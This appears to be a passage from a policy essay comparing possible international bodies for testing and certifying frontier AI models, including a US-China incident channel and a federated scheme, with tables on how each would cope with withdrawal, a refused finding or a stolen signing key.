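Treasury secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on 10 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment. The two governments also plan to share best practices for testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*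 (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The presidents discussed AI again that month in Shenzhen, and Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

This does not rule out most of the proposed stewards. Officials who compare testing methods are starting the work of writing a common protocol, and nothing they have announced would prevent joint research or a later treaty. But they have not created an inspector, a shared key or a list of accepted evaluators, so neither country can yet verify the other's claims. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the two countries' rivalry over chips, talent and military uses makes any talks on AI safety vulnerable to suspicion about intent and access.

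The incident channel could become useful sooner. American and Chinese security experts have warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). A channel fast enough for such a crisis could also carry notice of a stolen signing key. Sending that notice requires no inspections and reveals few secrets.

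A steward run jointly by the United States and China would have to keep working when relations between them were bad. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group with several subgroups that include technical officials and industry, and a joint review after each incident. The proposal adapts the format of the two countries' talks on military safety at sea. China cancelled those talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. The record of revoked keys could not go 20 months without updates, so each country should be able to add a notice to it without a meeting.

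### A federation under a common protocol

The last candidate assumes that such breakdowns will happen. Each country would run its own tests, choose its own evaluators and trust anchors, and pay for them. The members would share only a format for results and a record of revoked keys. Sheehan (2026) recommends something close to this in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He calls it "AI safety in parallel" and describes it as modest and pragmatic. Some of the pieces already exist. The UN Scientific Advisory Board noted in 2025 that the EU, the United States and China had all passed laws or started initiatives under which oversight bodies audit AI safety.

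Chinese proposals fit this model fairly well. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, calls for third-party tests that others can repeat. Systems would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and someone besides the developer would also hold those records. Another commentary from the center urges both governments to move quickly and cites signs that leading developers in both countries now agree on the importance of safety.

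In a joint statement in Venice in September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, called for national safety authorities and an international body to bring them together. The body would ensure that states adopted minimum measures, including model registration, and could later set verification standards, with market access depending on compliance. The proposal is a federation with something like Trager and colleagues' certification added.

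A federation is hard to capture because it has little central authority to take over. But it leaves the original problem largely unsolved, because if A's regulator tests A's developer and reports a pass, B still has to trust that report. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which reviews ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. B could run its own tests when A's developer wants to sell a model there, but those tests would not reveal a model that the developer uses only internally.

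Many countries without a frontier developer could not afford their own laboratory. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's advisory body on AI, most of whose 39 members came from outside the United States and China, proposed an exchange where countries could compare standards, a network of training centres with computing power, and a global fund. It also considered an agency with powers to verify and enforce, but decided not to recommend one yet. A federation could use the fund to pay for shared regional laboratories. If forty countries split a laboratory that cost $20 million a year, each would pay $500,000 a year, which is probably less than a useful laboratory of its own would cost.

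### Who would hold each function

Few of the proposals mention signing keys or revocation, so those entries mostly follow the organisations that the authors took as models.

| Candidate | Protocol | Trust anchors | List of evaluators | Tests | Revocation and disputes | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty agency | Agency | Agency | Agency's inspectors | Agency | Agency, then member states | Dues |
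| Certification of countries | Minimum standards from the organisation | Each country | Each country | Each country | Organisation judges only countries | Dues |
| Network of institutes | Members together | Each institute | Each institute | Shared methods, separate questions | Nobody yet | Each government |
| Nonprofit | Nonprofit | Nonprofit | Nonprofit | Outside laboratories | Nonprofit, then arbitrators | Fees and grants |
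| Industry-funded regulator | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator, then US government | Developers |
| Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Each auditor | Clearinghouse | Assigned auditors | Clearinghouse | Fees from developers |
| US-China arrangement | Both together | Each country | Each country | Each country | The two governments | Each country |
| Federation | Common standards body | Each country | Each country | Each country | Shared record, agreed forum for disputes | Each country |

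### Three shocks

The candidates for steward would cope very differently if the largest state withdrew its money and staff, a leading developer refused to accept a finding, or somebody stole a signing key.

| Candidate | Largest state withdraws | Developer refuses a finding | Key stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty agency | Shrinks and loses access to that state's developers | Member states decide, and may be deadlocked | One key to replace, but every recent result is in doubt |
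| Certification of countries | Continues among the rest | Home country must act or risk its certificate | One country's results are in doubt |
| Network of institutes | Loses its best-informed tester | Can publish the finding but not enforce it | One institute's results are in doubt |
| Nonprofit | Survives if others pay and it is based elsewhere | Withdraws a certificate that may not matter | One key to replace, but every recent result is in doubt |
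| Industry-funded regulator | Loses its legal authority | Can stop a US release once review is compulsory | All its results are in doubt |
| Clearinghouse | Loses its legal authority | Developer opts out | One auditor's reports are in doubt |
| US-China arrangement | Ends | Becomes a dispute between the two governments | The other country's signature still protects the result |
| Federation | Loses one member | Each country can bar the model from its own market | One country's results are in doubt |

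The World Health Organization has already faced the first shock, the departure of a major member. The United States, its largest funder, announced in January 2025 that it would leave and recalled its government's staff. The organisation cut its planned budget for the next two years by about a fifth and continued operating. An AI steward would suffer more because it would also lose the cooperation of the departing state's developers and perhaps its chip makers. In a federation, the remaining members would keep their own laboratories and could still require a test before allowing the departed state's models onto their markets.

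A refusal is harder to deal with, and the outcome depends mainly on how much business the developer could lose. Suppose that fixing the fault would delay a new model by a month, which would cost the developer at most a twelfth of a year's revenue, or about 8 per cent. If the countries that refuse to admit the unfixed model provide 1 per cent of its revenue, the developer would do better to leave those markets for a year than to accept the delay, but if they provide 20 per cent, it would do better to fix the model. Small countries in a federation therefore need to agree beforehand to act together on a serious finding. The American regulator could act alone once a law made its review compulsory, but it would protect other countries only if it chose to.

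Dividing signing authority among more keys makes a theft more likely but usually less damaging. If each key has an independent 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, a steward with one key has a 1 per cent chance of losing control of everything it signs. A federation of forty countries with one key each has a 33 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^40) of at least one theft, but a theft would normally affect only that country's results. That protection disappears if every market accepts any member's signature, as web browsers accept certificates from any trusted authority. If the United States and China both had to sign, a forger would need both keys. The chance of both being stolen in the same year is one in 10,000, but either country could block a true result by refusing to sign.

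These shocks could also happen together. A laboratory might fail the leading American model, the developer might reject the result, and the US government might support the developer by withdrawing its money and staff from the steward. If the steward's only signing key were in the United States, the failing result might never be signed. In a federation, the laboratory's own government could still sign it, and every other member would have to decide whether to keep the model out of its market.
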